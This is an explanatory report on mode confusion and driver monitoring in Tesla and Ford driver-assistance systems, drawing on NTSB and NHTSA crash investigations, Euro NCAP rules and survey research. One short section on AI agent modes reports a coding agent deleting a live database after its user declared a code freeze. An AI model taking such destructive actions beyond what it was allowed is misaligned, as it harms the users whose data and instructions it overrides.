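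In *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises*, John Rushby (2002) automated the search for mode confusions with model checking, a technique in which software explores every sequence of events that a model allows. He tested it on a known problem with the MD-88 airliner's autopilot. When the aircraft neared its assigned altitude, the autopilot switched to a "capture" mode to level off. If the pilot then adjusted the rate of climb, the autopilot left capture mode and the aircraft kept climbing past the assigned altitude. The software found this sequence by comparing the autopilot with a simple model of what a pilot would expect.

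The results depend on the model of the user. Engineers can take that model from a training manual, but drivers may never have read it. The software also can't estimate how often a confusing sequence will happen, or whether the user will notice in time. It is useful for finding confusing sequences that designers would otherwise discover through accidents.

### Tesla's inadvertent overrides

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed and following distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but cruise control stayed on. The car then held its speed with nobody steering, unless the driver realised that Autosteer had switched off.

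*Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a review by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, of 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA set aside 489 of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 111 of the remaining 467 crashes (24%), the car left the road after the driver inadvertently switched off Autosteer.

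NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators analyzed 55 of those 111 crashes in detail, using video, data logs and crash recorders. For the other 56, they relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts, plus video and logs in some cases. Of the 55 crashes analyzed in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the steering input cancelled Autosteer. The 111 crashes were generally less severe than the 211 frontal crashes, in which a Tesla ran into something ahead of it. None of the 111 was fatal, compared with 13 of the frontal crashes.

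The crash data show how drivers moved the wheel, but not what they believed. One driver might have bumped the wheel without noticing while reaching for something on the passenger seat. Another might have deliberately steered away from a truck and assumed that Autosteer would stay on. Both would be wrong about which mode was on, but the first would also be inattentive. NHTSA wrote only that drivers "may have inadvertently or unknowingly deactivated Autosteer", and named driver disengagement, combined with the system's design, as the key contributor. The 111 crashes are therefore good evidence that the design allowed dangerous confusion, but we can't tell from them how many drivers a better display would have kept safe.

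NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other Level 2 systems. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer, and switched Autosteer off if they persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested let drivers steer, suspended lane centring while they did, and then restored it automatically. According to the NTSB, Ford's hands-free mode also lets the driver steer and stays on as long as the car remains in its lane.

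Restoring lane centring automatically after the driver steers, as Tesla's rivals do, has two advantages. A small correction doesn't turn off steering assistance for the rest of the trip, and drivers have less reason to keep their hands off the wheel. NHTSA thought Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. However, automatic restoration is a mode change the driver doesn't command. If she lets go of the wheel before lane centring has returned, or on a road where it can't return, she could think for a few seconds that it is on when it is off.

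### Tesla's remedy

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Tesla acknowledged a higher risk of collision if drivers "fail to recognize when the feature is canceled or not engaged". It separately listed drivers who fail to recognise that Autosteer is operating where its abilities may be limited. These two failures correspond closely to the two kinds of mode confusion. Tesla said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

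The remedy for mode confusion was a new way to switch Autopilot on. Previously, one pull of a stalk started cruise control, and two pulls started both cruise control and Autosteer. Under the new "single-pull" option, one pull starts both, and a steering input that cancels Autosteer also cancels cruise control. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the car then slows down more noticeably, which alerts the driver that she has to take over.

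A small version of Degani and Rushby's method shows why this could help. Suppose both features are on and the driver turns the wheel far enough to cancel Autosteer. She may believe that this switches both off or leaves both on.

| Driver's belief after turning the wheel | Original setting | Single-pull setting |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is off | She is wrong: the car is still holding its speed | She is right |
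| Everything is still on | She is wrong: nobody is steering, and the car is still holding its speed | She is wrong: nobody is steering, but the car slows down |

The single-pull setting removes one mismatch but gives the driver only a physical clue about the more dangerous one, in which she thinks the car is steering. If the car leaves the lane within a second or two, the slowdown may come too late.

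Tesla also made the remedy optional on cars already on the road. Their owners had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). In a preliminary count of 20 relevant crashes involving cars with the updated software, NHTSA classified five (25%) as inadvertent overrides, almost the same share as before the recall. But 20 crashes are too few to conclude much, and some of these drivers may never have turned the new setting on. To find out whether the setting works, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile with it on and off. The agency asked Tesla for mileage before and after the recall, and for the number of cars using the setting each week.

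A menu setting can also cause mode confusion. According to Tesla's *Autopilot Features*, one press of a button on the steering wheel can start either cruise control alone or cruise control with Autosteer, depending on the setting. Someone who borrows the car, or who forgot what she chose months ago, may get a different mode from the one she expects. Tesla's newer system, FSD (Supervised), avoids this because drivers can't use cruise control or Autosteer separately while it is enabled.

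### Ford's two modes

Ford's BlueCruise also has two modes, which can look alike from the driver's seat because the car steers and controls its speed in both.

| | Hands-required mode | Hands-free mode |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | No restriction by road type | Mapped highways that Ford has approved |
| Checks on the driver | Gaze and force on the steering wheel | Gaze |
| Maximum cruising speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |

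The mode can change during a trip without the driver asking for it, for example when she accelerates past 80 mph. Ford shows a different icon on the instrument panel for each mode.

The NTSB obtained about ten minutes of data from the Ford in the fatal San Antonio crash, recorded earlier in the trip. During that time, the car moved several times between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice, when BlueCruise switched from hands-free to hands-required, the car displayed a visual alert instructing the driver to keep his hands on the wheel, and both times it detected force on the wheel within two seconds. The driver was evidently able to notice a mode change and act on it.

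The record ended about five and a half minutes before the crash, so it can't show what the Ford's driver thought at the end. The car was in hands-free mode, but confusion about which mode was on would not explain what happened, because both modes require the driver to watch the road. He may, however, have misunderstood what the mode could do if he did not know that above 65 mph its cruise control ignored stationary vehicles. An icon for hands-free mode doesn't alert the driver to a change of behaviour within that mode.

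### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove through an intersection at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD (Supervised), then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

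According to court records described in Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*, FSD signalled left and began to turn the wheel left. Someone then pressed the accelerator, the wheel turned right, and the car headed for the house. The driver told first responders that he had been using FSD while making deliveries and had passed out. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* adds that he had also pressed the accelerator at a stop sign shortly before, and that the car recorded no braking in the final minute. Investigators found no mechanical failure, and medical tests found no seizure, stroke, heart attack, alcohol or drugs.

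Pressing the accelerator may override the system without turning it off, although "override" can suggest that the driver switched it off. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the Model 3 manual, lists braking, pressing a button and steering by hand as ways to disengage the system, but not pressing the accelerator. The same page tells drivers that they may "assist the system by lightly applying the accelerator" if the car fails to move off properly at a stop sign or traffic light. In the older Autopilot, pressing the accelerator overrides cruise control but leaves Autosteer on, as Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* explains. Its author was not certain that FSD works the same way, but Electrek reports that it does. If so, the driver could be right that he was in FSD even if Tesla is right that he had overridden it.

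Whether he was confused depends on what he believed, and several explanations fit at least some of the evidence:

- He knew that FSD was on and wanted to go faster. Prosecutors point to searches on his phone such as "tesla fsd too timid". This would be deliberate misuse, although impatience with a cautious system hardly explains six seconds at full throttle towards a house.
- He meant to brake and pressed the wrong pedal, as Electrek suspects. This would be a mistake about the pedal. He could have known exactly which mode was on.
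- He lost consciousness, as he said. The medical tests did not find a cause, but someone who has passed out has no belief about the mode.
- He thought that FSD would still steer around obstacles or stop the car while he held the accelerator down. This would be mode confusion, because he would have been wrong about what the system does during an override.

Nothing made public so far shows that he held that last belief, so the crash cannot be counted as a confirmed case of mode confusion, even though he is confirmed to have overridden the system. The earlier press at the stop sign suggests that he was used to controlling the speed while FSD steered. Sharing control this way makes it harder for a driver to know which tasks are his at any moment, and it puts his foot on the accelerator when he may suddenly need the brake. The NTSB is still investigating all aspects of the crash.

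### Names and expectations

People form beliefs about a system before they use it, and its name is often the first thing they learn. NHTSA wrote that the name "Autopilot" suggests drivers are not in control and may lead them to trust the automation too much. It noted that other carmakers generally used words like "assist", "sense" or "team", which imply that the driver and the car work together.

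Survey evidence supports at least part of this. For *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them only the names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any other name, including "Super Cruise" and "ProPILOT Assist". Few thought a nap would be safe, but the share was higher for Autopilot (6%) than for the others (3%). These were impressions of a name, and some drivers may already have seen news or advertisements about Autopilot.

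Regular users can also have false expectations of their cars. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022) of the IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating their vehicle as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Autopilot's name most strongly implies self-driving, but it ranked second, which suggests that the name was not the main influence. Super Cruise users may have judged the system by how it behaved, since it allowed hands-free driving on approved highways. The three systems also attract different buyers, so it is hard to isolate the effect of name or design.

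In 2020 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, introduced people to the same Level 2 system under two invented names. People told about "AutonoDrive", in training that emphasised its benefits, expected more of it than people told about "DriveAssist", in training that emphasised its limits. The name and the training changed together, so the experiment could not separate their effects. But it shows that information from a maker can change what people expect the same car to do.

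In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Tesla had broken state law by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly in its marketing. According to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla has since stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. It had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. Because of these changes, the DMV did not suspend Tesla's licences to make and sell cars.

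Tesla has nevertheless gone to court to overturn the ruling, arguing that the state unfairly and baselessly portrayed it as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order in a separate private case that had allowed California customers to sue as a group over Tesla's self-driving claims (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. This dispute over group claims does not affect the DMV's finding.

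Giving a system a better name is an easy way to address one kind of mode confusion, because it may lower buyers' expectations of what the system can do. It doesn't help a driver who hasn't noticed that Autosteer switched off two seconds ago.

### Modes in AI agents

Some AI agents have separate modes for planning, asking before each action and acting alone. A programmer could think that a coding agent is only planning when it can already edit files. She might press the keyboard shortcut for switching modes once too often, or run several agents at once and forget which one she allowed to act. The agent's text may look much the same in either mode, so the only clue could be a small label near the input box.

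Users can also be wrong about what a mode does. Someone might assume that a mode for editing files freely also lets the agent run any command, or that an agent in a restricted mode can't send data over the internet. With general-purpose models, users can also describe a mode in ordinary language that the software doesn't have. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database after he told it that a "code freeze" was in effect. His instruction was only text for the model to follow, and no setting blocked the agent from making changes. Replit's chief executive responded that the company was working on a mode limited to planning and chat.

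Very little research has directly measured mode confusion in users of AI agents. Anthropic's figures on automatic approval and interruptions in Claude Code, for example, don't measure whether users knew which mode was on. Researchers could borrow a method from aviation and pause a session at random, hide the screen, and ask the user which mode the agent is in and whether it would need approval for its next action. They could then compare the answers with the actual settings. The same test would work after an automatic mode change, or with several agents running at once.

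## Driver monitoring as a test of attention

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to estimate a driver's attention from her physical behavior, since attention can't be measured directly. If she does not seem to be paying attention, the system warns her or intervenes. Most systems rely on the force she applies to the steering wheel, the direction of her head and eyes, or both.

### What the sensors measure

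A torque sensor measures twisting force on the steering wheel. Cars with electric power steering already have one, which made it a cheap choice for early Level 2 systems. Because it responds to turning force rather than touch, it may not detect a hand resting still on the wheel, but it will detect an occasional tug from a driver who is reading.

A camera pointed at the driver's face can do better, because software can estimate from the image which way her head and eyes are turned. Testers at Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, call a driver who turns her whole head towards something an "owl" and one who moves only her eyes a "lizard". Software that tracks only the head will miss a driver who reads a message on the centre screen while her face is towards the road.

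Even a perfect measurement of gaze gives only the direction in which someone is looking. It can't detect a wandering mind.

| Signal | How an attentive driver can fail | How an inattentive driver can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the wheel | Her hand rests too lightly to register | She tugs the wheel while reading |
| Head direction | She turns her head to check for traffic beside her | She looks down with her eyes only |
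| Eye direction | Dark sunglasses hide her eyes | She looks at a phone held in front of the road, or stares ahead while thinking of something else |

### Culver City and Mountain View

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on was following slow traffic in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire truck attending an earlier crash was stopped across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. The vehicle ahead of the Tesla changed lanes to go around the truck three or four seconds before the collision. With no vehicle to follow, Autopilot accelerated from 21 mph towards the speed the driver had set. The Tesla hit the fire truck at 31 mph, but nobody was hurt.

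According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds, about 4% of that time. The driver told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel and never saw the truck. A witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone or other device.

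The warning schedule allowed this. At highway speeds, that version of Autopilot waited three minutes without detecting force on the wheel before it showed a visual warning, or two minutes if there was no car ahead. Between 8 and 25 mph, it waited ten minutes. If the driver did not respond, the car chimed 15 seconds after the visual warning and again 10 seconds later. Five seconds after that, it chimed a third time and began slowing to a stop. Any detected force cancelled the warnings and reset the timer.

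In the last 13 minutes 48 seconds before the crash, the Tesla showed the visual warning four times and added a chime only once. The driver therefore responded to every warning, though the sensor could register only force. It detected none for the final 3 minutes 41 seconds, but the car gave no warning because traffic had slowed enough for the ten-minute limit to apply.

Tesla later cut that limit to two minutes. After the NTSB released its findings, the company said it had adjusted the intervals between warnings and that its system "prohibits the use of Autopilot when warnings are ignored" (Fortune, 2019). Neither measure would necessarily have prevented this crash. With a two-minute limit, the driver would have received a visual warning about 100 seconds before the collision. If he had responded with another brief tug, the next warning would have been due about 20 seconds after he hit the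 truck. The system would not have locked him out as long as he answered every warning.

The opposite error may also have occurred in his case. He said that he had kept a light touch on the wheel with his hand resting on his knee. The data can't show whether he did, because a touch that applied no force would not have been recorded. The NTSB attributed the crash to his inattention and overreliance, his use of the system contrary to Tesla's warnings, and an Autopilot design that "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task".

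On 23 March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and into the paved triangle between the highway and an exit ramp. The car struck the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the 38-year-old driver died. A metal cushion in front of the barrier should have absorbed some of the impact, but an earlier crash had damaged it and the state had not repaired it.

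The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* concludes that a game on the driver's phone had probably distracted him. It lists the car's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" as a contributing cause. The NTSB's 2018 preliminary report noted that the car detected his hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds before the crash, but not in the last six. His hands were detected for a much larger share of the time than the Culver City driver's, but this did not mean that he was watching the road.

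The NTSB had raised the same objection after an earlier fatal crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip and detected force on the wheel for 25 seconds. The NTSB reasoned that steering-wheel torque is a "poor surrogate" for engagement because driving is mainly a visual task and a driver may touch the wheel without checking the road. In recommendation H-17-42, issued in 2017, it asked six makers of Level 2 cars (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo) to "more effectively sense the driver's level of engagement" and to alert drivers who were not engaged.

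By August 2019, every company except Tesla had replied. In its 2026 report on the Ford crashes, the NTSB still lists the recommendation as open. It rates the responses of five companies as acceptable and that of the sixth, which it does not name there, as unacceptable. The NTSB can only recommend that a carmaker replace a sensor, not order it to.

### The San Antonio glances

Ford was not among the six because it did not yet make Level 2 cars. When it did, its BlueCruise system included a gaze-tracking camera, the kind of sensor the NTSB had wanted. Two Mach-Es in hands-free mode were nevertheless involved in fatal crashes eight days apart in 2024, and the recordings show two ways a driver's gaze can be a misleading sign of attention.

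The driver who hit the stopped Honda in San Antonio was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. He told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". The NTSB published the monitoring system's record of where he looked in the five seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Length of glance | Total time off the road in these five seconds |
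|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 4.0 s |

The driver spent 80% of these five seconds looking at the screen, yet the system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. This happened because, under Ford's rule, the car issued an alert only after he had looked away continuously for five seconds, and a 0.2-second look at the road reset the timer. None of his recorded glances at the screen lasted longer than 1.6 seconds, and each look at the road was long enough to reset the timer.

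Under this rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds without ever getting an alert. Her eyes would be off the road 96% of the time, and at 75 mph she would travel about 540 feet each time she looked away.

A glance of 0.2 seconds is a poor test of whether someone has checked the road. In one laboratory study cited by the NTSB, people could spot sudden, obvious hazards in clips of less than half a second, but half of the clips contained a hazard, so they were expecting one. In another, only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and participants missed 57% of the hazards. The second study is much closer to driving on a quiet highway at night.

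Euro NCAP's rules are stricter than Ford's in three ways. The limits below come from Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), except the two-second reset, which comes from the NTSB's summary of the rules.

| | Ford's 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 to 4 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No limit | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
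| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |

Euro NCAP's limit for one long look would not have caught the last five seconds either, because 1.6 seconds is well short of three. But the NTSB estimated that the driver had his eyes off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's limit of 10 for repeated looks. The estimate adds the 4 seconds from the table to the time he was looking away before two alerts to look at the road, which came 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each alert meant that he had been looking away for at least five seconds, and possibly eight if he was looking at the instrument panel, where Ford's first alert is silent.

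The estimate is slightly high, because most of the look that set off the first alert must have happened more than 30 seconds before the crash. Counting only the part within the last 30 seconds gives a total of at least 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches the limit. A monitor would also have been counting continuously, and by the second alert the previous 30 seconds included both long looks, which total 10 to 16 seconds.

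The result is less certain because the count resets after the driver watches the road for two seconds without a break. At least 13 seconds passed between the first alert and the start of the next long look, and the published data do not show where he was looking for all of that time. If the count reset then, the limit on repeated looks might have produced an alert only just before the crash, or none at all.

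The limit on single looks would certainly have applied. With a three-second limit, the second alert would have come at least 10 seconds before the crash, instead of 8. But he may not have needed the extra two seconds. The NTSB found that the road gave a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at his speed, so the Honda was already in view, nearly 900 feet ahead, when Ford's alert sounded. He presumably looked up, because the car did not escalate to a stronger alert. Then he returned to the screen. The alert had interrupted one glance without ending the distraction, and a monitor that resets after 0.2 seconds cannot distinguish between the two.

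### The Philadelphia phone

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford Mach-E through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in hands-free mode and well above the speed limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph. Both men died, one while standing beside the cars and the other while getting out of his.

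The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, compared with Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. She had received one alert to look at the road, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the system recorded her as looking through the windshield and classified her as attentive with high confidence.

The system also saved one picture of her from two seconds before the impact. She is sitting upright with her eyes open and her forearms against the steering wheel. Her left hand, at the edge of the frame, holds a dark rectangular object with her thumb wrapped around it. Investigators thought it was probably a phone, but they never got access to her phone. Her phone records showed no call or text at that moment, so what she was doing with the object remains unknown.

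In November 2024, investigators tested whether a phone could explain the reading by seating a man in the same position in a parked Mach-E at a Ford facility in Michigan. He held a phone at the top of the steering wheel and looked at it, first with the phone upright and then on its side. Both times the system recorded that he was looking through the windshield. When he put the phone away and looked at the top of the wheel, the system correctly recorded that he was looking towards the instruments.

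The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it does not capture the space between the top of the wheel and the windshield. The software estimates her gaze direction and assigns it to a zone, such as the windshield or the centre screen. If she holds a phone on the line between her eyes and the road, her eyes point in almost the same direction whether she is reading a message two feet away or watching a car 200 feet away. The software measured her gaze direction reasonably well, but that was not enough to show what she was looking at.

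The test involved one person in a stationary car, and he was three inches taller than the driver. It shows that the system could have missed a phone in that position, and the NTSB concluded no more than that from it. The NTSB also thought the driver had probably held the phone there to avoid alerts. If so, she may have learned where to hold it from the earlier alert.

A camera mounted higher, near the rear-view mirror, might have captured the phone, but Ford designed the Mach-E's monitoring system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. A drunk driver who looked straight ahead with no phone in her hand would also have passed. Another Ford feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it works only when she is steering by hand.

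### What ratings and laws require

Carmakers have strong commercial reasons to meet Euro NCAP's voluntary rules because buyers compare its star ratings. According to Auto Express, driver monitoring is now worth 25 points in Euro NCAP's "safe driving" category, up from two under the previous rules. Fifteen points are for detecting long looks away, repeated short looks and phone use. The other ten are for detecting drowsiness, sleep, impairment from drink or drugs, and unresponsive drivers.

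To earn any of them, a carmaker must have monitoring switched on at the start of every trip, and the driver must not be able to turn it off with one push of a button. The system has to work for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all skin tones, in daylight and near darkness, and with face masks and ordinary glasses. If very dark sunglasses stop the system from working, the car only has to tell the driver within ten seconds.

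Euro NCAP's July 2026 protocol has an exception relevant to the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB says Euro NCAP requires systems to detect a phone held high on the wheel, which Ford's system could not do. The protocol covers a phone held towards the left or right of the top of the wheel, or up against the windshield, but excludes the central part of the windshield, directly in front of the driver. A car could therefore earn full marks for phone detection and still record a driver looking at a phone held in line with the road ahead as looking at the road.

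Euro NCAP grades Level 2 systems separately, under its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). Each system gets one score out of 100 for how well it assists the driver and another for how well it keeps the driver engaged, and the lower of the two counts. A car that scores 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement receives 60. Its maker cannot raise that result by improving the steering without also improving the engagement score, which covers the system's name and advertising, its displays, its monitoring and how easily the driver can steer along with it. This is sensible because better automation gives people less reason to watch.

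The IIHS began rating the safeguards on Level 2 systems in March 2024. It tests whether a car detects when the driver's face or hands are in the wrong place, including when she is holding a phone-sized object, and whether simple tricks can defeat the monitoring. Of the first 14 systems it tested, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

European Union law has required a distraction warning in new models since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether or not the car has Level 2 automation. Above 50 km/h (31 mph), the car must warn a driver who looks down and away from the road for more than about 3.5 seconds. At lower speeds, the limit is six seconds. The limit applies to each look separately, so the San Antonio driver's short glances would not have exceeded it.

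UN Regulation 171 specifically covers Level 2 systems and applies in the many countries that approve cars under United Nations rules, including those of the EU but not the United States. The regulation requires the car to prompt the driver to look back at the road after at most five seconds of looking away, the same limit Ford used, and then to escalate.

These schemes also differ in what they expect if the driver ignores the warnings.

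| System or scheme | What follows ignored warnings |
|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot in the Culver City crash | The car starts slowing to a stop 30 seconds after the first visual warning |
| Ford BlueCruise in the 2024 crashes | Sound and vibration, then the car slows to about 6 mph, or stops if it can't detect the lane lines |
| Euro NCAP | The car may treat the driver as unresponsive three seconds after a distraction warning, and earns points if it intervenes |
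| IIHS | The car slows down, sends for help and locks the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip |
| EU distraction-warning law | Warnings only |
| UN Regulation 171 | The car brings itself to a stop, and repeated failures lock the driver out until the next trip |

Slowing the car protects a driver who has fallen asleep or passed out, for whom a penalty would be useless. A lockout is meant for a driver who could pay attention but has decided not to. Losing a feature he values gives him a reason to change that lasts longer than a chime. But he may be just as distracted when driving by hand, with less help from the car.

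Most systems lock drivers out only when they fail to respond to warnings. The drivers in Culver City, San Antonio and Philadelphia all seem to have responded in time. To catch people like them, a carmaker would have to count every warning, including those answered in time, and lock out a driver who received, for example, three in ten minutes. This would also penalise attentive drivers when the sensor wrongly judged them inattentive, so it is fair only if the sensor is accurate.

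### Whether warnings change what drivers do

Warnings affect behaviour in the short term. Mueller and colleagues at the IIHS studied 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for about a month. According to the NTSB's summary, every 3.2 miles on average the drivers received a first warning for having their hands off the wheel. They soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated, so the stronger ones became rarer. But they also looked away and did other things more often around the time of the warnings.

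The researchers concluded that escalating reminders change drivers' behaviour but do not necessarily make them more attentive. The drivers had learned to give the wheel the nudge that the sensor required. This fits Cooper and colleagues' finding that cars issued more warnings as the weeks went by, because a driver who treats the warning as a timer has no reason to look up before it sounds. This group was small and used a torque-based system. A camera at least requires the driver to look towards the road, so adapting to it should do more good, provided that a brief glance is not enough.

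An experiment by Victor and colleagues (2018), *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, suggests that monitoring drivers' eyes and hands may not be enough to ensure that they intervene. On a test track, drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably for about half an hour, then headed for a stationary car or large bag without braking. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Many had trusted the car to deal with it. Telling drivers beforehand about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes.

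This is a serious problem for driver monitoring, because those drivers would have passed any test of gaze or grip. They were watching the road but did not understand that they needed to act, which is closer to mode confusion than to distraction. On a test track, people may assume that the researchers won't let them crash, so the share of drivers who fail to act could be lower on public roads. And 72% of the drivers did avoid the object, which would have been hard to do while looking at their phones. Supervision requires watching the road, so a monitor that ensures this is worth having, but drivers must also understand when they need to act.

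Carmakers can also give drivers more to do. The NTSB cites research on systems that let drivers share the steering easily and that keep the car less precisely in the centre of its lane. Drivers can feel the imprecision and stay more engaged. The NTSB considers this approach stronger than warnings, but it works only in systems that require hands on the wheel. Buyers may also resist paying for steering that is deliberately less exact.

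### Standards and practice in 2026

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together, and asked NHTSA to make it mandatory. SAE never replied. In July 2025, NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest but that NHTSA could write a standard alone. NHTSA presented early research results that November.

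The NTSB announced its findings on the Ford crashes in March 2026 (NTSB (2026)). It asked NHTSA to require that driver monitoring in every new Level 2 car warn about short glances that add up over time, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object between the driver and the road, and repeat alerts soon enough to keep looks away short. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars. The first and third requirements are mostly a matter of software, and Euro NCAP's limits show that carmakers can meet them. The second is harder, since even Euro NCAP leaves out the most difficult position.

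Tesla has relaxed some of its checks. Since 2024, FSD (Supervised) has relied mainly on a cabin camera and has largely stopped asking drivers to tug the wheel while the camera has a clear view of their eyes. That change follows the NTSB's reasoning about torque. In December 2025, however, Elon Musk wrote that the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting at the wheel is illegal in almost every American state. A monitor that allows texting in light traffic no longer tests whether the driver is watching the road. The car instead determines when supervision is unnecessary, a decision that Level 2 leaves to the driver.

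An NBC News report found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary about the report. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), he asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards against a blocked driver-monitoring camera or drivers who use hats or sunglasses to interfere with it. Tesla and NHTSA did not immediately comment.

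The videos can't show how common sleeping is. People film what is unusual, some of the drivers may have been pretending, and nobody knows how many others slept unfilmed or were woken by the car within seconds. But if even a few of the videos are genuine, those cars failed the easiest test of driver monitoring, because a sleeping driver's eyes stay closed, whereas the San Antonio driver's kept returning to the road. Euro NCAP counts a driver as asleep after three seconds with eyes closed and as unresponsive after six. If a car met those limits and then slowed down, someone in the next lane would have little time to start filming.

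## Limits on where and how a system will run

Driver monitoring works only if a sensor can detect whether the driver is paying attention. A carmaker can avoid depending on monitoring in some places by building a system that won't run outside its operational design domain, whatever the driver does. If a car won't steer itself on roads with crossing traffic, nobody can rely too heavily on its steering there. A sandbox restricts an AI agent in much the same way.

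A carmaker has to decide which conditions its system can handle, and the car has to recognise them. Tesla had done much of this work before the first of two similar fatal crashes in Florida. But its software used the results to limit how fast Autopilot could go, not where drivers could use it.

### Two crossing trucks

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on was travelling at 74 mph on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof and killed the 40-year-old driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. Investigators found no sign that the car or its driver braked or steered to avoid the truck.

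Autopilot could not reliably detect traffic crossing its path, and no carmaker NHTSA contacted had designed its emergency braking for that situation. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on "highways and limited-access roads", and elsewhere described these as roads that vehicles enter and leave by ramps. US-27A has two lanes in each direction and a median, but side roads meet it at ordinary junctions.

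The car could identify the type of road from satellite positioning, a commercial map and a camera that read speed signs. Earlier in the trip, the driver had used State Road 24, which Tesla's software classed as "non-preferred" because it had no median. The software limited the car there to 5 mph over the speed limit. US-27A has a median, so it counted as "preferred", and the software would have allowed up to 90 mph where the limit was 65. Tesla therefore used different features to classify roads in the software and in the manual. A median helps prevent head-on collisions but doesn't stop a truck from turning across the road.

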